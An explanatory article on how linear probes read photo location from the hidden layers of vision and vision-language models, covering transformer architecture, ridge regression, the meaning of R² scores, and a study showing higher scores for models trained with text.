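# Reading geographic location from the hidden layers of vision and vision-language models with linear probes

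## How a linear probe reads location from a hidden layer

A linear probe is a small regression that researchers fit to the internal activations of a trained neural network to test whether a linear formula can recover some property of the input. To estimate where a photo was taken, the probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products, using one set of weights for latitude and another for longitude. The weights are the same for every photo.

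Developers trained these models to classify images, fill in missing parts of images, match images with captions or answer questions in words, not to produce coordinates. Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) probed models of all these kinds in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* and obtained higher scores from those whose training included text. They followed the procedure of *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), which probed text-only language models for the coordinates of named places.

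### From photograph to tokens

All the image models in the study by Locatelli and colleagues build on the Vision Transformer, or ViT. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted this design from language processing with as few changes as possible. The network first cuts an image H pixels high and W pixels wide into square patches of P by P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with P = 16 gives 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values.

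A learned linear map converts the values of each patch into a vector of D numbers, and the network adds a second learned vector, the position embedding, which marks the patch's place in the picture. The resulting vector is called a token, and the network processes the sequence of tokens just as a language model processes words. ViT also puts a [CLS] token (for "class") before the patch tokens. It starts out identical for every picture, and its vector at the last layer represents the whole image. D stays constant through the network. ViT-Base has 12 layers and D = 768, ViT-Large has 24 layers and D = 1,024, and ViT-Huge has 32 layers and D = 1,280.

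### What a layer adds to the residual stream

A transformer layer does not replace the vectors that enter it. It computes two updates and adds them, one after the other. Leaving out the normalisation steps:

h = x⁽ˡ⁾ + Attention(x⁽ˡ⁾)

x⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = h + MLP(h)

Here x⁽ˡ⁾ stands for all the token vectors that enter layer l, and MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a small network that processes each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a location signal can build up or fade over many layers.

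Attention moves information between tokens. For the token at position i, it computes a weighted sum, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a linear transformation of the vector at position j and the weights aᵢⱼ are nonnegative and add up to 1. The network computes new weights for each input. The [CLS] vector can therefore combine information from a shop sign in one patch and a road marking in another.

### Three kinds of model

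Vision-only models learn from images without any text, or with class labels only. The original ViT learns from labels that are just category numbers. Locatelli and colleagues probed a version trained on ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images in about 21,000 classes, and then on the smaller ImageNet-1k. A masked autoencoder uses no labels and learns to reconstruct image patches hidden during training. DINOv2 uses self-distillation, in which a "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network when the two receive differently altered views of the same image.

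Image-text encoders learn from pictures with captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced the best known, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Its contrastive objective trains an image encoder and a text encoder to produce similar vectors for a picture and its own caption, and less similar vectors for the picture and other captions. When captions name places, this objective favours image vectors that separate those places. MetaCLIP uses the same kind of objective, and SigLIP uses a variant of it. A location probe needs only the image encoder, so probing CLIP is much like probing DINOv2, since both turn image patches into a stack of vectors. The important difference between the two models is how they were trained.

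Generative vision-language models write text about a picture. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) describes their common layout. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a projector maps these vectors into the language model's input space, and the language model processes them together with the words. In the first LLaVA model, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, the projector was a single matrix W. It computed H = W·Z, where Z holds the encoder's output vectors and H holds the vectors that enter the language model. The vectors in H have the same width as the language model's word vectors, so both fit in one sequence.

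Three later models of this kind matter most for the location studies. The first is LLaVA-1.5, in which Liu, Li and colleagues replaced LLaVA's matrix with a two-layer MLP (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The other two are Qwen2.5-VL, from Alibaba's Qwen team (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025), and Gemma 3, from Google DeepMind's Gemma team (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) gives the projector sizes for LLaVA-1.5, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the patch and layer counts for the 4B version of Gemma 3.

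| | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Own ViT, 32 layers, D = 1,280 | SigLIP, about 400 million parameters |
| Input size | 336 × 336 pixels | Varies with the picture | 896 × 896 pixels |
| Between encoder and language model | Two-layer MLP, from 1,024 to 4,096 numbers per patch | Four neighbouring patches joined, then a two-layer MLP | 4,096 patches pooled into 256 vectors |
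| Language model | Vicuna 1.5 7B | Qwen2.5, 28 layers, D = 3,584 | Gemma 3, 34 layers, D = 2,560 |

Their training differs too. LLaVA-1.5 first aligns a frozen CLIP encoder with the language model using 558,000 image-text pairs, then learns to follow instructions from another 665,000 examples. Gemma 3 also keeps its encoder frozen, so any location signal in that encoder was learned before it was connected to the language model. The Qwen team trained its own encoder from scratch, starting with a CLIP-style stage, and later trained all three parts of the model together. A high score from Qwen's encoder could therefore come partly from the later stages.

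Some newer models don't arrange their parts in a simple sequence. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that feeds vectors from several encoder layers into several layers of the language model, so depth no longer follows a single path from first layer to last. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) describes Gemma 4 12B, which has no separate image encoder and feeds pixel patches straight into the language model.

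### Causal attention and the summary token

In an ordinary image encoder, every token can attend to every other token. Language models use causal attention, which sets the weight aᵢⱼ to zero whenever position j comes after position i, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Because the image vectors usually come before the text, the picture can change every vector in a question typed after it, but the question cannot change the vectors at the image positions. Only the last position has access to the whole input.

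Some models relax the rule that each token can attend only to earlier tokens. Gemma 3 lets image tokens attend to one another in both directions. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes a Google model whose image tokens can also attend to the prompt, so the question changes the image vectors.

A layer produces hundreds of vectors for one photo, but the probe needs only one. Locatelli and colleagues use a summary token: [CLS] in image encoders and the last token in generative models. The last token is a sensible choice because the model predicts its next word from that position, so visual information has to reach it before it can affect the answer. Theodoridis and colleagues add an average over all image positions, partly because most of their models have no [CLS] token. Averaging discards where each thing was in the picture.

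To test whether probing a single token put some models at a disadvantage, Locatelli and colleagues repeated their probes with the smallest and largest value of each activation across all tokens, joined into one longer vector. The vision-only models scored lower with this vector. This suggests that the patches did not hold location information missing from [CLS], at least not in a form that this kind of pooling would preserve.

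### Fitting the probe

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the features of each layer of an image classifier, without letting it influence the network. In ResNet-50, the probe's error on held-out pictures fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they measured. They also pointed out that a probe can predict labels other than the ones the network learned, as a location probe does. The technique then spread through research on language models, where researchers also found limitations, which Belinkov (2021) recounts in *Probing Classifiers*.

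Coordinates are continuous, so the location studies use regression in place of classification. The researchers run n photos through the frozen model and record the summary token at layer l. This gives a table A with n rows and d columns, one row per photo and one column per activation. The true coordinates form a table Y with n rows and two columns. The probe is a table of weights W with d rows and two columns, and ridge regression chooses it as follows:

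Ŵ = arg min over W of ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The squared double bars mean the sum of the squares of all entries. AW holds the predicted coordinates, so the first term is the total squared error in degrees. The second term penalizes large weights, and the positive number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best W has a closed form, Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix. Each λ has exactly one best W, so the search can't get stuck in a poor solution. Standard software also fits a constant for each coordinate, which the formula leaves out.

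The regression needs a penalty because the number of activations, d, is large relative to the number of photos. For the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL, d is 3,584. Locatelli and colleagues use 5,000 photos per image set and test in five rounds, which leaves about 4,000 for fitting in each round. Without a penalty, the regression would explain roughly 90% of the variance in location across its training photos even if the activations were pure noise (3,584/4,000 ≈ 0.9), and it would fail on new photos. The penalty shrinks the weights most along directions in which the photos barely differ, because a regression that fits chance patterns relies heavily on those directions.

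Leave-one-out cross-validation sets λ separately for each probe. For each candidate value, it fits the probe on all the training photos except one, predicts the location of the omitted photo, and repeats this for every photo. It then selects the λ with the smallest average squared error. Ridge regression doesn't require these repeated fits, because the error on left-out photo i equals eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), where eᵢ is the photo's error when the probe is fitted on all the training photos and hᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of A(AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀ.

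A linear probe can only weigh and add the values in a layer, so it measures how accessible the model has made location. Alain and Bengio give the basic reason for preferring it to a more flexible probe, which might predict better. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it cannot add information about the photo that was not already in the pixels. A powerful enough network could therefore learn geolocation from the raw pixels by itself, and its score would reveal little about the model under study. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) raises the same concern, that a larger probe may "learn the task".

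A linear probe could underestimate how much location information a model holds if the model encodes it along a curve. Locatelli and colleagues tested this with a non-linear probe, an MLP with one hidden layer, and found no significant gain for any model. Gurnee and Tegmark had found much the same for place names in text-only models. The gap between model families therefore does not seem to come only from using a linear probe. However, a few thousand photos are not many for training a flexible probe, so the test does not rule out more complicated encodings.

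Researchers fit one probe per layer. The 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL has 32 encoder layers and 36 language-model layers, so they fit 68 probes for each set of photos. Plotting the probes' scores against depth shows where location becomes readable and where it fades. The score does not always peak at the last layer, and in generative models, where it peaks can depend on whether a text prompt accompanies the picture.

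### Reading the score

The usual score is R², the share of variance in the true coordinates that the probe explains on photos it did not train on:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

In this formula, yᵢ is the true coordinate of photo i, ŷᵢ is the predicted coordinate, and ȳ is the mean of the true coordinates. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always predicts the mean scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that has a negative score.

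A high R² can still leave an error of many degrees. Dividing both sums in the R² formula by the number of photos turns the fraction into the mean squared error over the variance, so the typical error (the root mean square) equals the standard deviation of the target times √(1 − R²). If the longitudes in a set have a standard deviation of 70 degrees, an R² of 0.75, which many readers would call high, gives a typical error of 70 × √0.25 = 35 degrees. That is about the difference in longitude between Paris and Moscow. The error is about 49 degrees at R² = 0.5 and 22 degrees at R² = 0.9.

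The conversion from R² to degrees depends on how widely the photos are spread. If every photo came from Europe and the standard deviation were 12 degrees, the same R² of 0.75 would leave an error of 6 degrees. R² scores are therefore hard to compare between collections with different spreads. Because R² uses squared errors, a few photos placed on the wrong continent can also lower the score a lot, even if the probe places most photos fairly well. A probe can reach a respectable R² by telling countries apart, without distinguishing places within them.

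Degrees are also a poor measure of distance on a globe. Thirty-five degrees of longitude span about 3,900 kilometres at the equator and half that at 60 degrees north. If a photo was taken in Fiji at 179° east and the probe predicts 179° west, the error counts as 358 degrees, although the two points are only about 200 kilometres apart. Locatelli and colleagues acknowledge that great-circle distance, measured along the earth's surface, is better suited to geographic location. They kept squared error because it is smooth and convex, which makes simple probes easier to fit.

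A high R² on new photos means that a simple formula can decode location from the model's activations. As Gurnee and Tegmark stress, this does not show that the model uses the information to produce its output.

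## Probe scores across models and kinds of image

Locatelli and colleagues ran the same probing procedure on 18 models and 41 sets of photos. Forty sets come from Flickr, most of them built around one kind of subject, and the other contains photos of landmarks. The subject of a photo affected the probe scores at least as much as the choice of model. In the best model, LLaVA-1.5, R² ranged from 0.17 for photos of objects to 0.80 for photos of streets.

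### The photos

The Flickr photos belong to YFCC100M, a collection of about 99 million images that users published between 2004 and 2014. The researchers took 4.2 million of them with reliable coordinates and sorted these by subject. ResNet-152, an older image classifier, turned each photo into a vector, and k-means clustering grouped similar vectors. The researchers tried 19 numbers of clusters, from 10 to 100, and chose 40, roughly the point after which adding clusters no longer made the groups much tighter. Eleven clusters show buildings and other structures, eight show people, eight show landscapes, seven show objects such as food, drinks and vehicles, and three have no clear theme.

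The landmark set has one randomly chosen photo of each of 15,453 sites, drawn from a part of the Google Landmarks collection with 581,215 photos. A probe therefore can't locate the Eiffel Tower by matching its photo to another photo of the tower in the probe's fitting data, although the models' own training data may contain many such photos.

Both collections over-represent rich countries. The G7 countries supply 57% of the Flickr photos and Africa supplies 1.6%. To reduce the imbalance, the researchers divided the world into cells along administrative borders. Each cell contains at least one whole city-level district. The researchers merged districts with too few photos, first within a region and then across a country. They then drew 5,000 photos for each set, with at most five from any cell, so every set covers at least 1,000 cells.

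The cap made only a modest difference. In the Flickr sample, the G7 share fell to 44%, while Africa rose to 3.7%, Oceania to 4.5% and South America to 7.0%. In the landmark collection, Europe accounts for more than 67% of the photos, and sampling barely changed the continents' shares. Africa and Oceania each make up about 1%, or about 50 of the 5,000 landmarks.

Each score is the average of the five test rounds. The 95% confidence intervals are narrow, mostly 0.01 or 0.02 either way. However, photos from one cell can be split between the fitting and test data, so a test photo often has neighbours in the fitting data.

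### Scores by model

The averages below cover all the image sets, at each model's best layer, and the other columns show six individual sets. PT marks a Gemma model that has only been pretrained, and IT marks one that has also been instruction-tuned. Web-SSL DINO-7B is a vision-only model with seven billion parameters, trained on web images using DINOv2's method.

| Model | Type | Average R² | Streets | Landmarks | Signs | Text | Food | Objects |
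|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-MAE-base | Vision-only | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| ViT-MAE-large | Vision-only | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| ViT-base | Vision-only | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| ViT-large | Vision-only | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| DINOv2-base | Vision-only | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
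| DINOv2-large | Vision-only | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| DINOv2-giant | Vision-only | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| CLIP-base | Image-text | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Web-SSL DINO-7B | Vision-only | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Generative | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 4B IT | Generative | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
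| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Generative | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 3 12B IT | Generative | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 4B PT | Generative | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 3 12B PT | Generative | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| CLIP-large | Image-text | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| MetaCLIP-huge | Image-text | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
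| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Generative | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

Models trained with text score highest in every column, but the two groups overlap. CLIP-base leads DINOv2-giant by only 0.02 on average. It scores higher on 22 of the 41 sets and DINOv2-giant on 16, with three ties. DINOv2-giant does better on streets and buildings, while CLIP-base does better on people, food and sports. Web-SSL DINO-7B has a higher average than CLIP-base, so a vision-only model can acquire a fair amount of readable location information if it is large enough. But it needs far more parameters than CLIP-large, which reaches 0.48 with about 300 million. These models also differ in their training images, which the same study addresses with a matched-data comparison.

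Adding a language model does not by itself raise the score. CLIP-large, which is only an image encoder, has a higher average than every Qwen and Gemma model tested, some of which are many times its size. LLaVA-1.5 contains a CLIP encoder of the same architecture as CLIP-large and scores only 0.03 higher, so most of its location signal probably comes from that encoder. On landmarks, though, both Qwen models and the pretrained 12B Gemma score 0.02 or 0.03 higher than CLIP-large.

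Instruction tuning seems to lower Gemma's probe scores slightly, from 0.42 to 0.38 for the 4B model and from 0.44 to 0.42 for the 12B model. Gemma's image encoder stays frozen throughout, so the drop must arise in the parts that come after it.

### What the photos show

The ranking of subjects barely changes from model to model. Streets, buildings and landmarks rank near the top for almost all models, and loose objects, glowing lights and musicians near the bottom. Much of this must come from the photos themselves, since no probe could score well on a set full of photos that can't be located, whatever the model had learned. In *OpenStreetView-5M*, Astruc, Dufour and colleagues sort images by how much they reveal about their location. People, animals and indoor objects give vague hints at best, while a street view usually shows vegetation, architecture and road markings together. They judged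 that 35% of the images in Im2GPS3k, a common geolocation test built from Flickr photos, could not be located at all.

One would expect training on language to help most with signs and written text, and Locatelli and colleagues write that these two clusters are localizable for models trained with text in a way they did not observe for vision-only models. Their full results support this for written text, where DINOv2-giant scores 0.15 and the pretrained 12B Gemma scores 0.46. The contrast is much weaker for signs, which are among the best subjects for vision-only models too. DINOv2-giant reaches 0.45 on signs and Web-SSL DINO-7B reaches 0.57, both above CLIP-base at 0.43. A road sign's shape, colour and roadside surroundings vary by country and can be recognized without reading.

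LLaVA-1.5 leads DINOv2-giant by the most on large gatherings (0.67 against 0.27) and sports (0.66 against 0.27). These leads of 0.40 and 0.39 compare with 0.27 on signs and 0.20 on streets. One possible reason for the larger leads is that captions of matches and public events often name the team, city or occasion, which a model can't learn from the picture alone. The study doesn't test this explanation.

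The pattern partly reverses for wildlife. On photos of birds and insects, CLIP-base scores 0.15, lower than both DINOv2-giant (0.23) and ViT-large (0.17), which was trained only on numbered categories. Many of those categories are animal species, and species have limited ranges, so a model that separates species well will also separate some regions. CLIP-large reaches 0.33 on the same photos and MetaCLIP-huge 0.38, so training with text doesn't prevent larger models from scoring well.

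Locatelli and colleagues also tested whether the same activations encode location for different kinds of image. For every pair of image sets, they correlated the weights of the two probes. In LLaVA-1.5, the average correlation is 0.57 for latitude and 0.61 for longitude, so the probes for streets and food rely partly on the same activations. In DINOv2-giant both figures are about 0.30, and in ViT-MAE-base they are 0.14 and 0.10. Weak probes have noisier weights, which lowers these correlations even if the underlying pattern is shared. But noise can't fully explain the low correlations, because the pretrained 12B Gemma has one of the higher average R² values and correlations of only about 0.2.

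### Errors in kilometres

For five of the models trained with text, the study converts the landmark predictions into distances along the earth's surface. The median errors, in kilometres, are as follows.

| Model | Africa | Asia | Europe | North America | South America | Oceania | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B PT | 1,866 | 1,546 | 753 | 1,768 | 3,965 | 7,259 | 963 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,186 | 1,686 | 800 | 1,967 | 4,119 | 9,213 | 1,029 |
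| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 2,486 | 1,755 | 799 | 1,785 | 5,033 | 7,140 | 1,030 |
| CLIP-large | 2,441 | 1,950 | 828 | 2,001 | 8,152 | 5,258 | 1,092 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2,247 | 1,689 | 960 | 1,891 | 4,225 | 9,720 | 1,174 |

On the easiest kind of photo, or close to it, an R² of around 0.75 goes with a typical error of about 1,000 kilometres. The two measures also rank the models differently. Qwen2.5-VL-7B ties for the highest R² on landmarks but has the largest median error of the five models. Unlike R², the median doesn't depend on how large the worst half of the errors are.

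Even for European landmarks, the probes' errors are similar in size to those from answering "Frankfurt" every time. Frankfurt is about 640 kilometres from London, 960 from Rome and 1,450 from Madrid. But that method requires knowing already that the landmark is in Europe, and predicting this from the activations seems to be a large part of what the probes achieve.

On the landmark set, a probe can have a high R² for longitude even if it can't distinguish locations within Europe. Suppose that longitudes have a standard deviation of 60 degrees over the whole set and 12 degrees within Europe, which supplies about 67% of the photos. If a probe predicted the average European longitude for every European landmark and the correct longitude for all the others, its R² would be only 0.67 × 12²/60² ≈ 0.03 below 1. It would score about 0.97 while giving landmarks in Portugal and Poland the same longitude.

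### Regional differences

Errors are smallest in Europe for all five models and far larger in South America and Oceania. This is partly an effect of least-squares regression. If the activations fit both London and Sydney, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is a point between them, and the midpoint of their coordinates is in the sea off southern India. Because two thirds of the photos used to fit the probes are from Europe, uncertain predictions drift towards Europe, which adds little error for a European landmark but thousands of kilometres for an Australian one. The regional gap therefore doesn't directly measure how much information the models encode about each continent.

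Astruc and colleagues found a similar pattern with a geolocation model they trained on millions of street photos. Its errors were higher in South America, where training images are sparse. But worldwide, the correlation between image density and error was only −0.25, so the number of photos is not the only factor.

The second regional measure is proximity error, the share of candidate places that lie closer to the true location than the prediction does. It reverses the ranking of the continents, with the five models scoring between 0.20 and 0.31 in Europe, between 0.025 and 0.054 in South America and between 0.011 and 0.016 in Africa. A prediction that is off by 800 kilometres in Europe has hundreds of other landmarks closer to the true location, while one that is off by 2,000 kilometres in Africa has very few.

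Locatelli and colleagues take the low proximity errors to mean that the models' predictions generally fall in the right part of the world, except in Oceania. This cannot be true of CLIP-large in South America, where its median error is 8,152 kilometres. The continent is less than 8,000 kilometres long, so at least half of the predictions fall outside it. The proximity error is still low (0.054) because the surrounding ocean has few landmarks to count against the prediction.

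A third measure describes whether errors clump on the map. A prediction counts as good if it falls within 1,000 kilometres of the true location. The score is zero if good and bad predictions are mixed at random, and rises as they separate into patches. The pretrained 12B Gemma has the lowest scores on every continent, from 43 in Europe to 53 in South America and Oceania. Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranges from 64 in Africa to 84 in Oceania. Most vision-only models also show strong clumping, with predictions bunched around the densest parts of the dataset. Even in Europe the scores are far from zero, so a probe that does well in one part of the continent may do badly in another.

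Training data may contribute to such differences. *No Filter* (2024) compares image-text encoders trained on English-only data with others trained on worldwide data, measuring how well a classifier can name a photo's country from the encoder's features after ten examples per country. Accuracy rises from about 16% to 26% with the worldwide data. More data also helps. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), the error on a similar ten-example test falls from 56.9% with one billion training examples to 50.2% with ten billion and 47.6% with a hundred billion. The last tenfold increase barely reduces the error on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, from 25.6% to 24.9%.

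### Coordinates as a target

R² in degrees has further distortions. The jump in longitude at the 180th meridian affects mainly New Zealand and the Pacific islands, since few other inhabited places lie near it. Europe is much more affected by the fact that degrees of longitude get shorter towards the poles. At 50 degrees north, an east-west error of 500 kilometres counts about 2.4 times as much in squared degrees as at the equator. Locatelli and colleagues value squared error both for its convenience in fitting and as a transparent measure of how much location signal the activations carry.

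Predicting the sine and cosine of each coordinate and converting back can remove the jump. When Astruc and colleagues did this with features from a frozen CLIP encoder, using a small nonlinear network instead of a linear probe, the mean error rose from 2,992 to 4,797 kilometres. They attribute the increase to the nonlinearity of the conversion.

When the network predicted latitude and longitude, its answer fell in the right country for 35.7% of the photos. When the same network was trained on the same features to choose among countries instead, that figure rose to 56.3%, although the mean error in kilometres hardly changed. A regression on coordinates can therefore leave a good deal of country information unused.

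Wei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report a comparable effect in *X Marks the Spot*, using a far more powerful method. They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise step by step into a prediction, to locate street photos from the features of two frozen image encoders. The mean error was 1,604 kilometres when it generated raw coordinates and 878 kilometres when it generated vectors from GeoCLIP, a model that links coordinates to photos of the places. Low probe scores may therefore reflect the use of latitude and longitude as the output format, as well as the model.

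### Other tests of the same encoders

Results on another set of photos partly support the probes' ranking of encoders. Astruc and colleagues built a dataset of 5.1 million street images from 225 countries and territories, keeping every training photo at least one kilometre from every test photo. They trained the same small network on features from several frozen encoders of about 300 million parameters each. The mean error was 1,688 kilometres with OpenAI's original CLIP, 1,888 with MetaCLIP and 2,233 with DINOv2, which agrees with the probe results. But a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a public set of two billion image-text pairs, had an error of 2,358 kilometres, slightly worse than DINOv2. The choice of image-text data changed CLIP's error by 670 kilometres, more than the 545-kilometre gap between OpenAI's CLIP and DINOv2.

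*TIGeR* (2026) describes a retrieval model that matches webcam images and social media photos to the best-fitting coordinates in a gallery. Its average error was 204 kilometres with CLIP as the image encoder, 563 with DINOv2 and 4,140 with a masked autoencoder, the same order as in the probe study. With SigLIP 2, a newer encoder trained on image-text pairs, the error was 1,966 kilometres, much worse than with DINOv2. Training with text evidently does not guarantee good location features, at least in this system. Both studies train extra networks on top of the encoders, so their distances are not directly comparable with those of linear probes.

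The two kinds of encoder may also hold different information. *VidTAG* (2026), which predicts GPS tracks from video, combines CLIP with DINOv2. Replacing DINOv2 with SigLIP, which is trained with text, made the results worse, which suggests that text training isn't all that matters.

### Newer models

The models in the 2026 probe study date from 2020 to 2025. No comparable location probes appear to have been published yet for their open successors, such as DINOv3, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. Researchers have applied linear probes to some of these models, but for information other than geographic location. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reads the positions of people and animals within a picture from DINOv3, with an R² of 0.88, and *CueClash* (2026) probes Qwen3-VL-4B for the layout of a scene. *GeoBiaset* (2026) tests Qwen3-VL-8B on geolocation, but from the model's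 written answers.

The closest result to a probe score for DINOv3 comes from Wei and colleagues, who tested their diffusion model with different image encoders. With *DINOv3* (2025) features alone, the model found the right country for 77.7% of street photos, with a mean error of 1,206 kilometres. With StreetCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned for geolocation, it scored 81.0% and 975 kilometres, and with both encoders, 82.6% and 878 kilometres. The gap of three percentage points between DINOv3 and StreetCLIP is small, given that StreetCLIP was fine-tuned for this task. It may mean that newer vision-only models have caught up, or that a strong decoder trained on 4.9 million images can extract location information that a linear probe trained on 4,000 would miss.

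## Controlled comparisons of training with and without text

Models trained with text get the highest probe scores, but they also differ from vision-only models in training images, size and length of training, any of which could raise a score. To isolate the effect of text, Locatelli and colleagues compared two model families that draw on the same image collection. MetaCLIP encoders learn from pictures with captions, and Web-SSL encoders learn from the pictures alone. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) created Web-SSL to test whether vision-only models trail CLIP because they lack text or because they usually learn from different data.

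### The same collection with and without captions

The table gives R² on landmark photos. All the models take images of 224 by 224 pixels. The number of training examples includes repeats, so four passes through two billion images count as eight billion examples.

| Model | Training | Parameters | Training examples | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP-base | Images with captions | 87 million | 12.8 billion | 0.53 |
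| MetaCLIP-large | Images with captions | 300 million | 12.8 billion | 0.70 |
| MetaCLIP-huge | Images with captions | 600 million | 12.8 billion | 0.73 |
| Web-SSL DINO-300M | Images only, DINOv2 method | 300 million | 2 billion | 0.26 |
| Web-SSL DINO-1B | Images only, DINOv2 method | 1 billion | 2 billion | 0.39 |
| Web-SSL DINO-7B | Images only, DINOv2 method | 7 billion | 8 billion | 0.56 |
| Web-SSL MAE-300M | Images only, masked autoencoder | 300 million | 2 billion | 0.11 |
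| Web-SSL MAE-1B | Images only, masked autoencoder | 1 billion | 2 billion | 0.14 |

At 300 million parameters, the model trained with captions scores 0.70 and the better of the two vision-only models scores 0.26. The probe on the caption-trained model is typically off by 55% of the coordinates' standard deviation, compared with 86% for the probe on the vision-only model. Larger vision-only models do better, but the one with seven billion parameters scores only slightly higher than MetaCLIP-base, which is 80 times smaller.

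The advantage extends beyond landmarks. In the full results, MetaCLIP-huge scores higher than Web-SSL DINO-7B on all 41 image sets, by 0.16 on average. The lead is smallest on buildings (0.07) and streets (0.08), where the vision-only model already does well. It is largest on cars (0.59 against 0.33), other vehicles (0.44 against 0.22), and birds and insects (0.38 against 0.17).

MetaCLIP-huge does not seem to be a better encoder in general. Fan and colleagues connected various frozen encoders to the same language model, trained each combination on the same data and averaged its scores on 16 visual question-answering benchmarks. MetaCLIP-huge scored 54.9 and Web-SSL DINO-7B scored 55.2, although the two differ by 0.17 in how well a linear probe can read a landmark's location.

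### What the comparison leaves uncontrolled

The 300-million-parameter models are the same size, but MetaCLIP-large had 6.4 times as many training examples as its Web-SSL counterparts. Some of the gap between 0.70 and 0.26 could come from this longer training. Two other pairs in the table suggest that it is not the main cause. Web-SSL DINO-7B had 8 billion examples, much closer to 12.8 billion, and 23 times as many parameters as MetaCLIP-large, yet it scores 0.14 lower. MetaCLIP-base also beats Web-SSL DINO-1B by 0.14, although its parameters multiplied by its training examples, a rough measure of computation, come to only about half as much. (This measure leaves out the text encoder that MetaCLIP trains alongside the image encoder.)

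Fan and colleagues tested how longer training affects a vision-only model, but they did not test its knowledge of location. When they increased the number of training examples for the seven-billion-parameter model from two billion to eight billion, its average on the question tests rose only from 53.9 to 55.2, while its average on tests of reading text and charts rose from 31 to 39. Longer training might therefore help the smaller Web-SSL models with photos that contain signs.

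It is also uncertain whether both families used the same version of the image collection, which Locatelli and colleagues call simply the MetaCLIP dataset. *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes three versions. The smallest, with 400 million image-text pairs, comes from 15 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, dated January 2021 to January 2023. The versions with 1 billion and 2.5 billion pairs come from 90 snapshots that go back to 2013. MetaCLIP-huge almost certainly learned from the largest version, the only one for which Xu and colleagues report a model of that size. The base and large models could have learned from either the smallest or the largest, since *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) notes that pretrained encoders are public for both.

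Web-SSL's two billion images match none of the three versions. Fan and colleagues trace them to 15 snapshots from the same two years, but Xu and colleagues found only 1.6 billion usable pairs in their 15 snapshots. So the two families share a source and a selection method, but probably not the same set of images.

This mismatch is unlikely to matter much. Xu and colleagues tested their encoders on Country211, in which a model has to name the country where a Flickr photo was taken. The large model's accuracy was 30.9% with the 400-million version and 34.0% with the 2.5-billion version, while a base model's was 22.6% and 22.7%. Model size made a much bigger difference, with accuracy on the 2.5-billion version rising from 22.7% for that base model to 37.2% for the huge one.

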